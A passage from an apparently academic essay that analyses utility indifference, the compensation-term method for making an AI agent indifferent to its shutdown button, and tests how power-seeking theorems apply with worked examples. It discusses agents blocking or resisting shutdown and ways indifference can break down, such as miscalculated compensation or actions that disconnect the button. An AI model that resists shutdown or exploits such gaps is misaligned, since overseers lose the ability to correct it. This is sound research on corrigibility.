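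The adjustment needs to be made separately for each history, because a single adjustment across histories can leave the agent with a reason to resist shutdown. *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an online discussion of the proposal, gives the example of an AI that may or may not have a backup copy. The AI values every outcome at 2 except being destroyed without a backup, which it values at 0. If the designers make one adjustment for both cases together, they add 1 to the value of destruction. The AI is then indifferent on average, but if it learns that it has no backup, it values destruction at 1 and survival at 2, so it again has a reason to resist. With separate adjustments, it values destruction and survival equally at 2, whether or not it has a backup.

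The same grouping means that an indifferent AI would gain nothing by buying a lottery ticket and arranging its own destruction if it lost. A participant in the discussion suggested that the AI would do this to get the value of a win either way. Armstrong replied that the AI would already have lost the lottery in both of the worlds that the formula makes equal.

But the formula can break down if one result of X becomes impossible, because U(E₀) is a total divided by a probability. If X depends on a computer's random number generator, and the AI works out in advance that the result will be 1, then the worlds with X = 0 have zero probability and U(E₀) becomes zero divided by zero. Armstrong therefore recommends a quantum measurement, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment, so that the AI can't rule out either result. For the same reason, designers should make p very close to 1 but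 not equal to it.

### The compensation term

Soares and colleagues adapt the idea to an ordinary shutdown button, with no random event between the button and the agent. Their model has three steps:

1. The agent takes an action a₁.
2. The programmers press the button or don't, and the agent makes an observation o. Some of the possible observations, which form the set Press, mean that they pressed it.
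3. The agent takes a final action a₂.

The agent's utility function is

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if o is not in Press,

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if o is in Press,

where U_N is the baseline utility, U_S is the shutdown utility and f is the compensation term:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first part is the utility the agent expects after a₁ if nobody presses the button, and adding it removes the agent's reason to prevent a press. The second part is the shutdown utility it expects after a₁ if somebody presses the button, and subtracting it removes the agent's reason to cause a press.

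If the agent expects a value of 8 without a press and 1 from shutting down, the compensation is 8 − 1 = 7, and a press leaves it with 1 + 7 = 8. If a different first action raised the expected value without a press to 20 and left the value of shutdown at 1, the compensation would be 19, and a press would leave the agent with 20. If the expected value without a press fell to 0 instead, the compensation would be −1, and a press would leave the agent with 0. Unlike the fixed reward, the compensation therefore changes with the value the agent expects without a press. In a model with more than three steps, it has to be recalculated for every partial history, much as Armstrong's adjustment is.

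After a press, the agent picks whatever maximises U_S alone (Theorem 3), so the compensation doesn't interfere with the shutdown itself. This is because the compensation, f, depends only on the first action. By the time the agent chooses a₂, f is a constant, and adding the same constant to every option doesn't change which one is best. The definition is therefore not circular, even though f is defined in terms of how the agent will act after a press, which depends on U, which includes f.

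*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) uses nearly the same correction to replace any goal u with any other goal v. When the goal switches, the correction subtracts the value the agent expects from v and adds the value it would have expected from keeping u. Shutdown is the special case in which v is the goal of shutting down.

### What the agent maximises

The main result is Theorem 4. Let q now be the probability of a press after a given action a₁. The expected utility of a₁ is an average over the two cases:

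E[U; a₁] = (1 − q) × E[U | no press; a₁] + q × E[U | press; a₁].

If nobody presses the button, U is just the baseline utility, so

E[U | no press; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

If somebody does press it, U is the shutdown utility plus the compensation:

E[U | press; a₁] = E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁).

Substituting the definition of f gives

E[U | press; a₁] = E[U_S | press; a₁] + E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

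The two shutdown terms cancel, leaving

E[U | press; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

Both cases therefore have the same value, and since their weights, 1 − q and q, add up to 1,

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

The probability of a press no longer affects how much an action is worth to the agent. In the example with the programmers, leaving the button alone is now worth 8, while distracting or alarming them is worth 7. The agent therefore won't give up any baseline utility just to change that probability.

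The shutdown utility also drops out of what the agent maximises, so the agent has no incentive to pass its shutdown behaviour on to systems it builds (Theorem 6). The agent can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when there is bad news, because this raises the utility it expects if the button isn't pressed. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss.

Theorem 5 restates the result in terms of behaviour. The agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed nobody would press the button. If the agent then observes that nobody has pressed it, it goes on acting like an ordinary U_N-maximiser. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, likewise describe the agent as "effectively assuming that a shutdown instruction cannot occur".

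This can make it a poor planner by ordinary standards. Suppose a robot can do a small job worth 5 today or a larger one worth 8 next week, but not both. There is a 99% chance that someone will press its button tomorrow, whatever it does. If shutting down is worth nothing, an ordinary U_N-maximiser does the small job, because waiting has an expected value of only 0.08. The shutdown-indifferent robot compares 5 with 8 and waits, so it will probably do neither job. Armstrong's 2015 paper proves a similar result for an agent whose goal is about to change.

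The robot can correctly estimate a 99% chance that the button will be pressed and still act as if it will stay unpressed. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief" and compare it to a bet on a coin. Someone certain that the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will someone who thinks the coin is fair but will receive the same fixed amount if it lands heads, whatever they bet.

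A participant in the online discussion proposed giving the agent the false belief itself, noting that this would have much the same effect on its choices. Armstrong objected that the agent might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and that after the button was pressed it would know that something "impossible" had happened. Changing the agent's values instead avoids both problems.

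Soares and colleagues adjust the value of the case where the button is pressed to match the case where it isn't. If designers instead adjusted the unpressed case to match the pressed one, the agent would act as if a press were certain. Armstrong makes the same point about the outside event.

### The link to the power-seeking theorems

Theorem 5 shows that until a shutdown-indifferent agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it makes the same choices as an agent that maximises U_N in a different environment. This makes it possible to apply the power-seeking theorems to the agent, even though they don't obviously apply to U, whose compensation term isn't a reward for the current state. U_N can be an ordinary goal, such as winning chess games.

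That different environment is the *conditioned environment*, meaning the original one given that nobody presses the button. Suppose an action leads to a press 50% of the time, to outcome Y 30% of the time and to outcome Z 20%. In the conditioned environment, the same action leads to Y 60% of the time and to Z 40%.

We can therefore ask what most baseline utilities favour in the conditioned environment, instead of what most compensated goals favour in the original one. There is no button press to avoid in the conditioned environment, so the theorems can't give a reason to avoid one. But the agent still has to choose between other actions, and some may leave it with more options than others.

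### What the construction takes for granted

This works only if the designers calculate the compensation using the agent's own probabilities. Suppose they calculate that the agent should expect 8 without a press and set the compensation at 7, but the agent expects 12. A press would then leave it with 8 instead of 12. Leaving the button alone is worth 10 to the agent. Distracting the programmers lowers its utility by 1 but is still worth 10.7 overall, so the agent has a reason to resist. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the calculation to use the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong. An agent with a wrong model stays indifferent, but the model can still lead it to make bad choices.

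Carey and Everitt also require that both a press and no press have some chance of happening after every action. If an action makes a press certain, the agent has no expectation for the case without one, so the compensation is undefined. Armstrong uses a quantum event to prevent the same division by zero, but an ordinary button has no such event.

The designers must also define what counts as a press. Armstrong (2015) notes that "the button would never be pushed" is hard to express in basic terms, which is one reason for using a single random event on the wire that carries the signal. The agent is indifferent only to the event its designers have defined. If people cut the power instead, it receives no compensation and has the usual reasons to stop them. The timing of the compensation also matters. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that if the compensation matches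 only what the agent expects once it can already be shut down, the agent can still gain by avoiding that situation.

The shutdown utility is also a problem. Soares and colleagues assume that programmers already have one, which they admit is unrealistic. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all its machinery at once could endanger people nearby, and taking the building down safely might require parts of the agent to keep running for days. Carey and Everitt add that turning off one computer is not enough when a system runs an electricity network or has passed its work on to other agents.

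Finally, the method requires a utility function that designers can find and edit. One critic in the online discussion doubted that an advanced AI would have one, and expected its values to be spread across a huge number of internal calculations. Armstrong answered that designers need to be able to apply the adjustment, but don't need to understand the function well enough to predict what it will lead to. That is an advantage over specifying good goals from scratch, but it doesn't help if there is no separate utility function to adjust. Armstrong's 2015 version also requires that the utilities be bounded, or at least that the agent can achieve only a limited amount of utility, since otherwise the expected values in the formula might not be finite.

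## Which assumptions of the theorems survive indifference?

A shutdown-indifferent agent makes the same choices as a maximiser of its baseline utility, U_N, in the conditioned environment, where nobody presses the button. So the assumptions of the power-seeking theorems have to hold for U_N in that environment. Most of them do, as long as the agent is choosing between outcomes other than shutdown. The assumptions that fail are the ones used to show that most goals favour avoiding the button.

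### An example with four outcomes

The following example, which does not come from the literature, is small enough to count every goal. An agent can settle in a modest region, which leads to a single outcome, M, or in a resource-rich region, where it can later choose between two outcomes, R1 and R2. It can also block its shutdown button or leave it alone. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that somebody presses it, which leads to a fourth outcome, shutdown. Blocking the button takes no effort or resources, and is no easier in the rich region.

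Suppose R1 is worth 3, shutdown 2, M 1 and R2 0. An ordinary agent treats shutdown like any other outcome, with a value of 2. For a shutdown-indifferent agent, the compensation term replaces the 2 with the value the agent would have expected without a press, which is 3 in the rich region and 1 in the modest one.

| Plan | Value to an ordinary agent | Value to a shutdown-indifferent agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
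| Rich region, block the button | 3 | 3 |
| Rich region, leave it alone | 2.5 | 3 |
| Modest region, block the button | 1 | 1 |
| Modest region, leave it alone | 1.5 | 1 |

Both agents go to the rich region, but only the ordinary one has a reason to block the button.

There are 24 ways to assign the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the four outcomes. An ordinary agent prefers the rich region whenever R1 or R2 is worth more than M, which is true in 16 of the 24. It prefers to block the button unless shutdown is the best outcome, so it prefers blocking in 18 of the 24.

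The designers of a shutdown-indifferent agent choose values only for M, R1 and R2, since the compensation determines the value of shutdown. There are six ways to assign 3, 2 and 1 to these outcomes.

| | Rich region against modest region | Blocking against leaving alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, 24 goals | 16 to 8 | 18 to 6 |
| Shutdown-indifferent agent, 6 goals | 4 to 2 | 0 to 0, with 6 ties |

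(The compensation is undefined if a press is impossible, so strictly speaking blocking should leave a small chance of one. With a chance of 1%, all the counts stay the same.)

Goals that favour blocking the button are no longer a majority, but two-thirds of the goals still favour the rich region. Even among the six ordinary goals that make shutdown the best outcome, four favour the rich region, because the agent might not be shut down and would then want the better of R1 and R2. The example assumes that resources don't help the agent block the button. If they did, an ordinary agent would have a second reason to acquire them, but an indifferent agent would not.

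### Why the majority for blocking disappears

The 2021 results assume that reward depends only on the state, not on how the agent reached it. A shutdown-indifferent agent's combined utility violates this assumption, because the compensation f(a₁) depends on the earlier action. In the first table, shutdown is worth 3 after one choice of region and 1 after the other, although the terminal state is the same. A single reward for shutdown would have to equal both the value of M and the value of the better of R1 and R2, so it could make the agent indifferent only for goals that favour neither region.

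One could restore state rewards by splitting shutdown into two states, shutdown-after-modest and shutdown-after-rich. Their rewards would have to change whenever the agent's prospects did. If a flood made R1 unreachable, for example, the reward for shutdown-after-rich would have to drop from 3 to 0. But in a fixed environment each state would have a fixed reward, and one could try to apply the theorems to these rewards.

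The swapping argument then fails. The goal in the first table assigns 3 to shutdown-after-rich and 0 to R2. Swapping these values makes leaving the button alone worth 1.5 in the rich region and blocking it worth 3. The new goal favours blocking, as the argument requires, but an agent with this goal is no longer indifferent to shutdown.

For an ordinary agent, these swaps produce the whole majority. For each of the six goals that make shutdown the best outcome, swapping the value of shutdown with that of M, R1 or R2 gives three goals that favour blocking, which accounts for all 18. Condition 2 of Turner and Tadepalli's Definition 3.5 requires the new goals to belong to the set under consideration, but the set of shutdown-indifferent utilities excludes them. Their simpler result, Proposition 3.4, doesn't apply either, because it assumes a set of goals that is closed under every permutation.

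Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about shutdown relies on the same sort of swap. As Thorstad explains, they start with a reward function that makes shutting down optimal and swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a *recurrent* state, which some policy is guaranteed to return to. If the agent is patient enough, shutting down is then no longer optimal. Designers who use utility indifference rule out this swap, whatever else training or design leaves open.

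Indifference doesn't create a majority for leaving the button alone, though, because all six goals tie and ties don't count towards "most". Theorem 3.6 is still true here, since its conditions concern only goals that strictly favour leaving the button alone, and none of the six do. But its guarantee reduces to the trivial claim that zero is at least as large as a multiple of zero.

The breach of condition 2 matters more when the compensation is slightly wrong. Suppose the designers set it 0.1 too high for every goal. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.05 more than blocking it under all six goals, so no swap within the set leads to a goal under which blocking is better. Anyone who applied the usual theorem would get the wrong answer for every goal. If the compensation is 0.1 too low, blocking is better under all six. Either way, the result depends on the designers' error, not on how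 many outcomes the agent can reach.

### What a tie does and doesn't rule out

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad sets out, shows why a tie is useful. Thornley's agent can leave a button alone or make a press less or more likely. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers its prospects without a press to its prospects with one will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it. A shutdown-indifferent agent has neither preference. The tie in the example follows directly from one of the six assumptions, which is that if an agent values two prospects equally, it doesn't care how much probability moves from one to the other.

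An agent that is indifferent between blocking the button and leaving it alone may still block it. If it breaks ties at random, it blocks the button half the time. With the values in the first table, a Boltzmann-rational agent goes to the rich region 88% of the time and blocks the button 50% of the time.

By Theorem 4 of Soares and colleagues, the agent ranks actions only by the baseline utility it expects without a press, so any small difference in that utility determines whether it prefers to block the button. If blocking raises that utility by 0.01, perhaps because the wiring takes up useful space, the agent prefers blocking under all six goals, and if blocking lowers it by 0.01, the agent prefers to leave the button alone under all six.

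Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference can produce a policy with a weak form of the safety property they want, but their proof needs several added assumptions, including that the people in charge stay vigilant and that the agent can still obey a shutdown instruction no matter what it did earlier. An indifferent agent's utility function gives it no reason to avoid blocking its shutdown button, and blocking the button may violate the second assumption.

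### Does it matter how many states represent shutdown?

Thorstad objects that the usual count depends on how one models shutdown. In the *Dreamland* example, the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can, say, count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave it. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of either room in the eight-state environment, and by the same reasoning as before, most goals favour going there.

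Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive options. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to fix. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike. But then the number of states isn't a good guide to what the agent wants, and it doesn't show much that designers usually model shutdown as one state.

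In the four-outcome example, an ordinary agent's count is sensitive to the number of shutdown outcomes. If the agent can choose among three kinds of shutdown after a press, there are six outcomes and 720 ways to assign them six different values. Blocking the button is now best under 360 of these assignments and leaving it alone is best under the other 360, compared with 18 and 6 before.

Dividing shutdown into several kinds doesn't change the count for a shutdown-indifferent agent. The compensation cancels whatever the best kind of shutdown is worth, so the button still produces a tie, and the agent still prefers the rich region under 4 baseline goals and the modest region under 2. That part of Thorstad's objection has no force here, but the same worry applies to the regions. If M were divided into three outcomes that the agent could choose between, there would be 120 baseline goals, and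 the agent would prefer the modest region under 72 of them and the rich region under 48.

### Fewer goals or a different decision rule

One way to describe indifference is that the agent still maximises expected utility, but its designers restrict its goals to those on which someone pressing the shutdown button is as good as nobody pressing it. Another is that the agent can have any baseline goal but follows a different decision rule, ranking actions by the baseline utility it expects given that nobody presses the button.

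The two descriptions lead to the same choices. Under the second, a baseline goal can assign a value to shutdown, so there are again 24 goals, but the rule ignores that value. Each of the six rankings of M, R1 and R2 therefore appears four times among the 24. Four of the six rankings favor the rich region, so 16 of the 24 goals favor it and 8 do not. Under all 24, the agent is indifferent about the button.

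They also agree on why most goals no longer favor blocking shutdown. If designers restrict the set of goals, swapping the value of shutdown with another value produces a goal outside the set. If designers change the decision rule, the swapped goal is still in the set, but the swap doesn't change how the agent ranks blocking the button against leaving it alone.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly distinguishes two approaches to shutdown, "indifference" for methods that modify the reward and "ignorance" for agents that behave as if an event were certain not to happen. It credits Armstrong with showing that the two are equivalent in a certain sense.

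The second description is easier to use with the theorems because swapping the values of outcomes can break the agent's indifference. Suppose M is worth 3, R1 is worth 1 and R2 is worth 2, so that shutdown is worth 3 after the modest choice and 2 after the rich one. If we swap only the values of M and R1, M is worth 1 but shutdown after the modest choice is still worth 3, so the agent is no longer indifferent. The designers would have to recalculate the compensation, lowering the value of shutdown to 1 after the modest choice and raising it to 3 after the rich one. No relabelling of the original five values can produce this new goal, because the original has two 3s, two 2s and a 1, and the new one has two 3s, two 1s and a 2.

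If we relabel the combined utilities and keep only the results that are indifferent, the six goals fall into two orbits. In one orbit, two goals favour each region, and in the other, both goals favour the rich region. The total is still 4 to 2 for the rich region, but a two-to-one majority is no longer guaranteed in every orbit. The guarantee is restored if the goal parameter is instead the baseline utility and the agent computes the compensation afterwards.

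### What still holds for the other outcomes

With U_N as the goal parameter, the choice between regions meets all three conditions of Definition 3.5. M is the best outcome under two of the six baseline goals. For each of these two goals, swapping M's value with either R1's or R2's gives a goal that favours the rich region. The four resulting goals are all different, and all are possible baseline goals. The choice is therefore retargetable with multiplicity 2, and Theorem 3.6 guarantees the two-to-one majority found by counting.

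The agent doesn't need to be optimal either. Turner and Tadepalli's result for decision rules based on expected utility still applies if one uses the options' probabilities in the conditioned environment. Another result of theirs covers an agent that draws a fixed number of options at random and takes the best. If it draws two from M, R1 and R2, with repeats allowed, it is more likely to end up in the rich region for four of the six baseline goals.

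Indifference even removes an obstacle to applying Proposition 6.9, one of the 2021 results. The proposition compares two actions, and for optimal actions it requires that the agent can't reach the same states by a third action. In the original environment, the agent reaches the rich region for certain if it blocks the button and half the time if it doesn't. In the conditioned environment, it gets there for certain either way.

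Turner and colleagues call two actions *equivalent* if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, and equivalent actions don't count as a third route. So Proposition 6.9 applies to the choice between regions at every discount rate, and blocking the button is in effect the same action as leaving it alone.

Condition 2 can still fail if the designers use only the two baseline goals that rank M first, just as it failed for the Pac-Man designers who always ranked death first. Thorstad makes a related point with the choice between helping an old lady cross the street and robbing her. Someone who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100 could in principle have had these values reversed, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have ended up that way. Utility indifference rules out only the swaps that involve shutdown, so the designers still have to choose the baseline goal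 well.

### Checking the conditioned environment

For an agent that acts over many steps, the designers recalculate the compensation at each step. The conditioned environment is then another Markov decision process, whose transition probabilities are the original ones conditioned on nobody pressing the button at that step. This adds no new states, so a finite environment stays finite. The construction requires that the chance of a press depends only on the current state and action, and that a press is never certain.

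Conditioning can create or destroy copies of one set of options within another, so it is harder to tell in advance whether one set contains a copy of another. Suppose the agent can't block the button, and people press it 90% of the time if the agent goes to the rich region but only 1% of the time if it goes to the modest one. For an ordinary agent, the rich region offers a 10% chance of R1 or R2 and a 90% chance of shutdown. No relabelling can match this with a 99% chance of M, so the theorems don't apply, and the 24 goals split 12 to 12. The conditioned environment has no presses, so the rich region contains a copy of the modest one, and the count is again 4 to 2 in favour of the rich region.

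Conditioning can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the modest option leads to outcome X 30% of the time, and the shutdown button is pressed the other 70%. In the rich region nobody presses the button, and the agent can choose either a 30% chance of Y and a 70% chance of Z, or the reverse. Swapping X with Y and shutdown with Z turns the modest option into the first of these gambles. For an ordinary agent, the rich region therefore contains a copy of the modest option, and Proposition 6.9 applies.

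If nobody presses the button, however, the modest choice certainly leads to X. The agent then faces the earlier choice between a certain outcome and two gambles. That choice has no copy, and four of the six goals favour the side with fewer options.

The difference between these cases is whether the relabelling moves shutdown. If it leaves shutdown where it is, then each modest plan has the same chance of a press as the rich plan it matches. Conditioning divides the remaining probabilities in both plans by the same number, so they still match. If the relabelling moves shutdown, as in the example with X, Y and Z, there is no such guarantee. (The agent may also be able to arrange for a press to follow bad news, which would change the conditioned probabilities further.)

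Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness in an environment can make the copy condition of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy. People who press a button in response to what they see could easily add such randomness. Turner and colleagues leave sets that are only "almost similar" to future work, so the theorems don't cover a case with even a slight mismatch, though the tendency itself might well survive.

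The theorems also assume that the environment stays the same when the goal changes. This could fail if people know the baseline goal and more closely watch agents that want the rich region. That is less of a problem for an indifferent agent, because conditioning removes the effect of the closer watch entirely as long as the chance of a press depends only on the goal and the agent's action. The effect remains only if people also respond to chance events that follow the action, and do so differently for different goals.

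However, the agent's policy is optimal under the conditioned probabilities and can be bad under the true ones. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* suggests that a better formula wouldn't fully solve this. It proves that no agent can robustly and coherently meet two conditions. One is a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown, and the other is having sensible preferences between actions that leave the probability of the event unchanged. The second condition seems to fail for the robot that passes up a small job today for a larger one it will probably never do.

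### POWER and other ways of being destroyed

A state's POWER doesn't change when the agent becomes indifferent to shutdown, because POWER is an average over goals and doesn't depend on the agent's own goal. With the same uniform rewards as before, the rich region has a POWER of 2/3, and the modest region and shutdown each have 1/2.

An agent that goes to the rich region and blocks the button therefore gets a POWER of 2/3. If it leaves the button alone, its expected POWER is halfway between 2/3 and 1/2, or about 0.58. By Turner and colleagues' definition, blocking seeks more POWER. But the shutdown-indifferent agent has no preference between the two, and will leave the button alone if blocking has any downside.

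Proposition 6.6 and the part of Proposition 6.9 about POWER still hold in the original environment because they describe the environment, not the agent's choices. But we can no longer infer from them that the agent will tend to block the button. Inferences from them about which region the agent will choose are no weaker than before.

The agent's indifference is also limited to the button. Suppose the four-outcome example has no button, but a fire has a 50% chance of destroying the agent unless it installs sprinklers. The compensation doesn't apply to fires, so destruction has an ordinary baseline value. Of the 24 ways to assign values to destruction, M, R1 and R2, installing sprinklers is better in 18 and worse in 6. Blocking the button was better for an ordinary agent by the same majority.

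Corollary 6.14 gives the general version for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. If the agent can be destroyed without the button, and can settle in at least two other states, avoiding destruction is average-optimal for most baseline goals. The same reasoning applies if a rival system would destroy the agent or a person would cut the power without pressing the button.

This can undermine the button indirectly. If installing the sprinklers also disconnects the button, the shutdown-indifferent agent installs them just as readily, because it loses nothing when the button is disconnected, and the count is still 18 to 6.

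### Verdicts on the eight assumptions

The table applies each assumption to the choice about the button and to choices between other outcomes, such as the two regions.

| Assumption | Blocking the button or leaving it alone | Choices between other outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite states | Holds, but doesn't produce a majority | Holds, since conditioning adds no states |
| Reward attached to states | Fails for the combined utility, because the compensation depends on the earlier action | Holds if U_N is a reward on states |
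| Known dynamics | The two actions are equivalent in the conditioned environment | Holds for the conditioned probabilities, provided they don't vary with the baseline goal |
| Containing a copy | Both actions offer the same options | Needs a check in the conditioned environment |
| Goal set closed under the permutations used | Fails, because swaps that involve shutdown produce goals that aren't indifferent | Holds if the designers allow the swapped baseline goals and recalculate the compensation |
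| Retargetability | Fails, because no change of baseline values breaks the tie | Holds |
| Strict counting | Every goal ties, so none counts | Works as before |
| Average reward, for Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 | Gives no reason to avoid a press | Still needed, and still gives most goals a reason to avoid destruction by other means |

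## Do the surviving results predict resource acquisition?

In the four-outcome example, the agent still favours the resource-rich region under most baseline goals after the designers make it indifferent to shutdown. But the example assumes that the rich region leads to two outcomes and the modest one to only one. It doesn't show that real resources add options in this way. Turner and colleagues address that question only in their conjecture about resource accumulation, and they write that they "do not yet formally understand" when or why seeking POWER disempowers others.

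### Two routes to the conjecture

There are two possible arguments for the conjecture. One, the shutdown route, is that resources help an agent avoid being switched off, as the padlock does for the chess robot. The other, the options route, is that resources let an agent reach more outcomes, as the second computer does for the robot.

A small change to the four-outcome example separates the two. Suppose the agent can block its button only in the rich region, perhaps because blocking takes money. The counts for the rich region against the modest one are then:

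| | Agent can block the button in both regions | Agent can block it only in the rich region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, 24 goals | 16 to 8 | 18 to 4, with 2 ties |
| Shutdown-indifferent agent, 6 goals | 4 to 2 | 4 to 2 |

One of the goals for which indifference to shutdown changes the agent's choice assigns values of 3 to M, 2 to R1, 1 to R2 and 0 to shutdown. An ordinary agent likes M best, but it has a 50% chance of being shut down in the modest region, so going there is worth 1.5. Going to the rich region and blocking the button is worth 2, so it does that instead. A shutdown-indifferent agent with the same values for M, R1 and R2 compares 3 with 2 and goes to the modest region.

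Indifference to shutdown therefore rules out the argument that agents will acquire resources to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't affect the argument that they will acquire resources to gain options. The case for resource acquisition then depends on whether resources add options.

### When resources add options

The theorems apply if the branch with more resources contains a copy of the branch with fewer. The simplest case is an agent that could acquire a resource, leave it unused, and otherwise do everything it would have done without the resource, at the same times and with the same probabilities. For example, we can pair each state in which the chess robot doesn't own the second computer with the state in which it owns the computer but leaves it idle. Swapping the states in each pair turns every plan without the computer into a plan with it, and switching the computer on makes further plans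 possible.

Turner and colleagues expect many environments to have this kind of regularity because their states combine separate factors, such as which room a robot is in and where it stands in that room. Whether the robot owns a computer could be another factor.

If buying the computer takes a day, the robot reaches everything else a day late, and no relabelling can make up for that at discount rates below 1. The delay doesn't affect long-run average reward, so Theorem 6.13 can still apply to an agent that maximises that average. It applies most clearly at what Turner and colleagues call a fork in the road, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Claiming the only mine in the area might be one. Earning money often isn't a fork, because an agent that passes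 up some money today may be able to earn it tomorrow. If a patient agent can go back and forth between having the money and not having it, the two situations give it almost the same POWER.

There are at least three ways the rich branch can fail to contain a copy of the modest one, or fail to be the better choice despite having more options.

Acquiring one resource can rule out other options. Suppose a laboratory robot can afford either a large machine with two uses or a set of small tools with three, but not both. The machine may sell for far more, but if the five uses all have different values, the small tools are the better choice for 60% of the goals.

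**Acquisition can provoke opponents.** Suppose an agent can keep its present territory, which leads to outcome M for certain, or try to seize more. Half the time it succeeds and can choose between R1 and R2. Otherwise a rival retaliates, which leads to W1 or W2 with equal probability. No relabelling of the outcomes turns the certainty of M into one of these gambles, so the theorems don't apply, and which option is better under more goals depends on the kind of goal. If one outcome is worth 0 and the other four are worth 10, there are five possible goals, one for each outcome that could be worth 0. Keeping the territory is better under two of them, seizing more is better under one, and the options tie under the other two. If instead one outcome is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, seizing more is better under four goals and keeping the territory is better under one.

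**Acquisition can be a detour.** Turner and colleagues give an example of an action that leads to more POWER but is usually not optimal. The following layout has the same numbers. A robot in a hallway can enter a warehouse, which leads to a shop, which leads to an office, or it can enter the shop directly. It can stay in any of the three rooms but can't go back. With uniform rewards and a discount rate close to 1, the warehouse has a POWER of about 3/4, because the robot can still settle in the best of three rooms, and the shop has a POWER of about 2/3, because only two rooms remain. But entering the warehouse is optimal only if it is the best of the three rooms, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, it delays the robot's arrival in a better room.

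An agent often holds resources only temporarily, on the way to something else. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would delay the delivery.

### Premise shifting

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues have proved the wrong premise, an objection called *premise shifting*. The usual argument that AI systems will disempower people uses shutdown avoidance to explain why we couldn't just switch off a system that tried to take over, but shutdown avoidance doesn't show that a system would try. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad applies the objection more widely, arguing that some theorems support keeping options open rather than seeking power, and that others show that an agent has some incentive without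 showing that the incentive is strong.

A defender has a partial reply when the agent is indifferent to shutdown. The result that survives indifference compares two branches that don't involve the button, so the defender no longer has to explain how avoiding shutdown leads to acquiring resources. But that leaves the defender with only the argument from options, which Thorstad also objects to.

Perhaps an agent needs resources both to pursue more options and to stop people from using those resources to close options off. Thorstad replies that humans also like to keep their options open, but very few would cause a catastrophe to do so. People also have one fewer way to close off options that matter to an indifferent agent, since it doesn't care whether the shutdown button is pressed.

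Resource acquisition might instead follow from the tendency to seek POWER. Thorstad points out that POWER only measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. This seems a good objection to the claim that the agent will disempower people, but a less convincing one to the claim that it will acquire resources, since an agent that wants to save the whales might well want a fleet of ships.

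### A theorem about resources

One power-seeking result is directly about resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to formalise Omohundro's argument. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, which announced the result in *New paper* (2015), several years before Turner and colleagues' theorems.

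Their model works as follows:

1. The universe consists of a finite number of regions, each of which is in some state.
2. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there.
3. Each action can change the region's state, use up resources and produce new ones. The agent keeps any resources it didn't allocate.
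4. Each region's final state has a utility, and the agent chooses the strategy with the highest total.

A resource is anything that makes actions available, so the model can represent energy and matter but also machines and techniques.

An agent is *indifferent to a region* if all of the region's states have the same utility. (This has nothing to do with indifference to shutdown.) A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a region that always gives back the resources it uses and at some point produces new ones. Building solar panels is the standard example, since they eventually return more energy than they cost. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about cheap lunches:

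*Theorem 1.* Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and the region contains a cheap lunch that needs only resources some optimal strategy leaves unused. Then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

*Theorem 2.* Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, and let u be the most utility it can get from the other regions without taking resources from that one. If a cheap lunch in that region would supply what the agent needs for a plan elsewhere worth more than u, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

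By Theorem 3, the same is true of an agent that does care about the region, as long as the utilities of the region's states differ by at most Δ and the plan elsewhere is worth more than u + Δ.

The proof of Theorem 3 compares an agent that takes nothing from the region with one that takes the cheap lunch. The first gets at most u elsewhere, plus at most the value of the region's best state. The second gets more than u + Δ elsewhere, plus at least the value of the region's worst state. Since the best and worst states differ in value by at most Δ, the second agent gets a higher total.

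Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a *Bit Universe*, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn any bit, which permanently destroys it and gives the agent one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with a different weight for each region.

Suppose that people live in a region with the bits 1, 0, 1, and that another region has the bits 0, 0, 0. (These numbers are invented.) Each 1 in the other region is worth 1 to the agent, and each 1 in the people's region is worth w. Without the people's bits, the best the agent can do in the other region is to burn one bit and use the energy to set another to 1, so u = 1. If it burns all three of the people's bits, it can set all three bits in the other region to 1, which is worth 3. What it does depends on w:

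| Value of w | What the agent does to the people's region | Total utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Burns all three bits | 3 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Burns the 0 and leaves both 1s | 2 + 2w |
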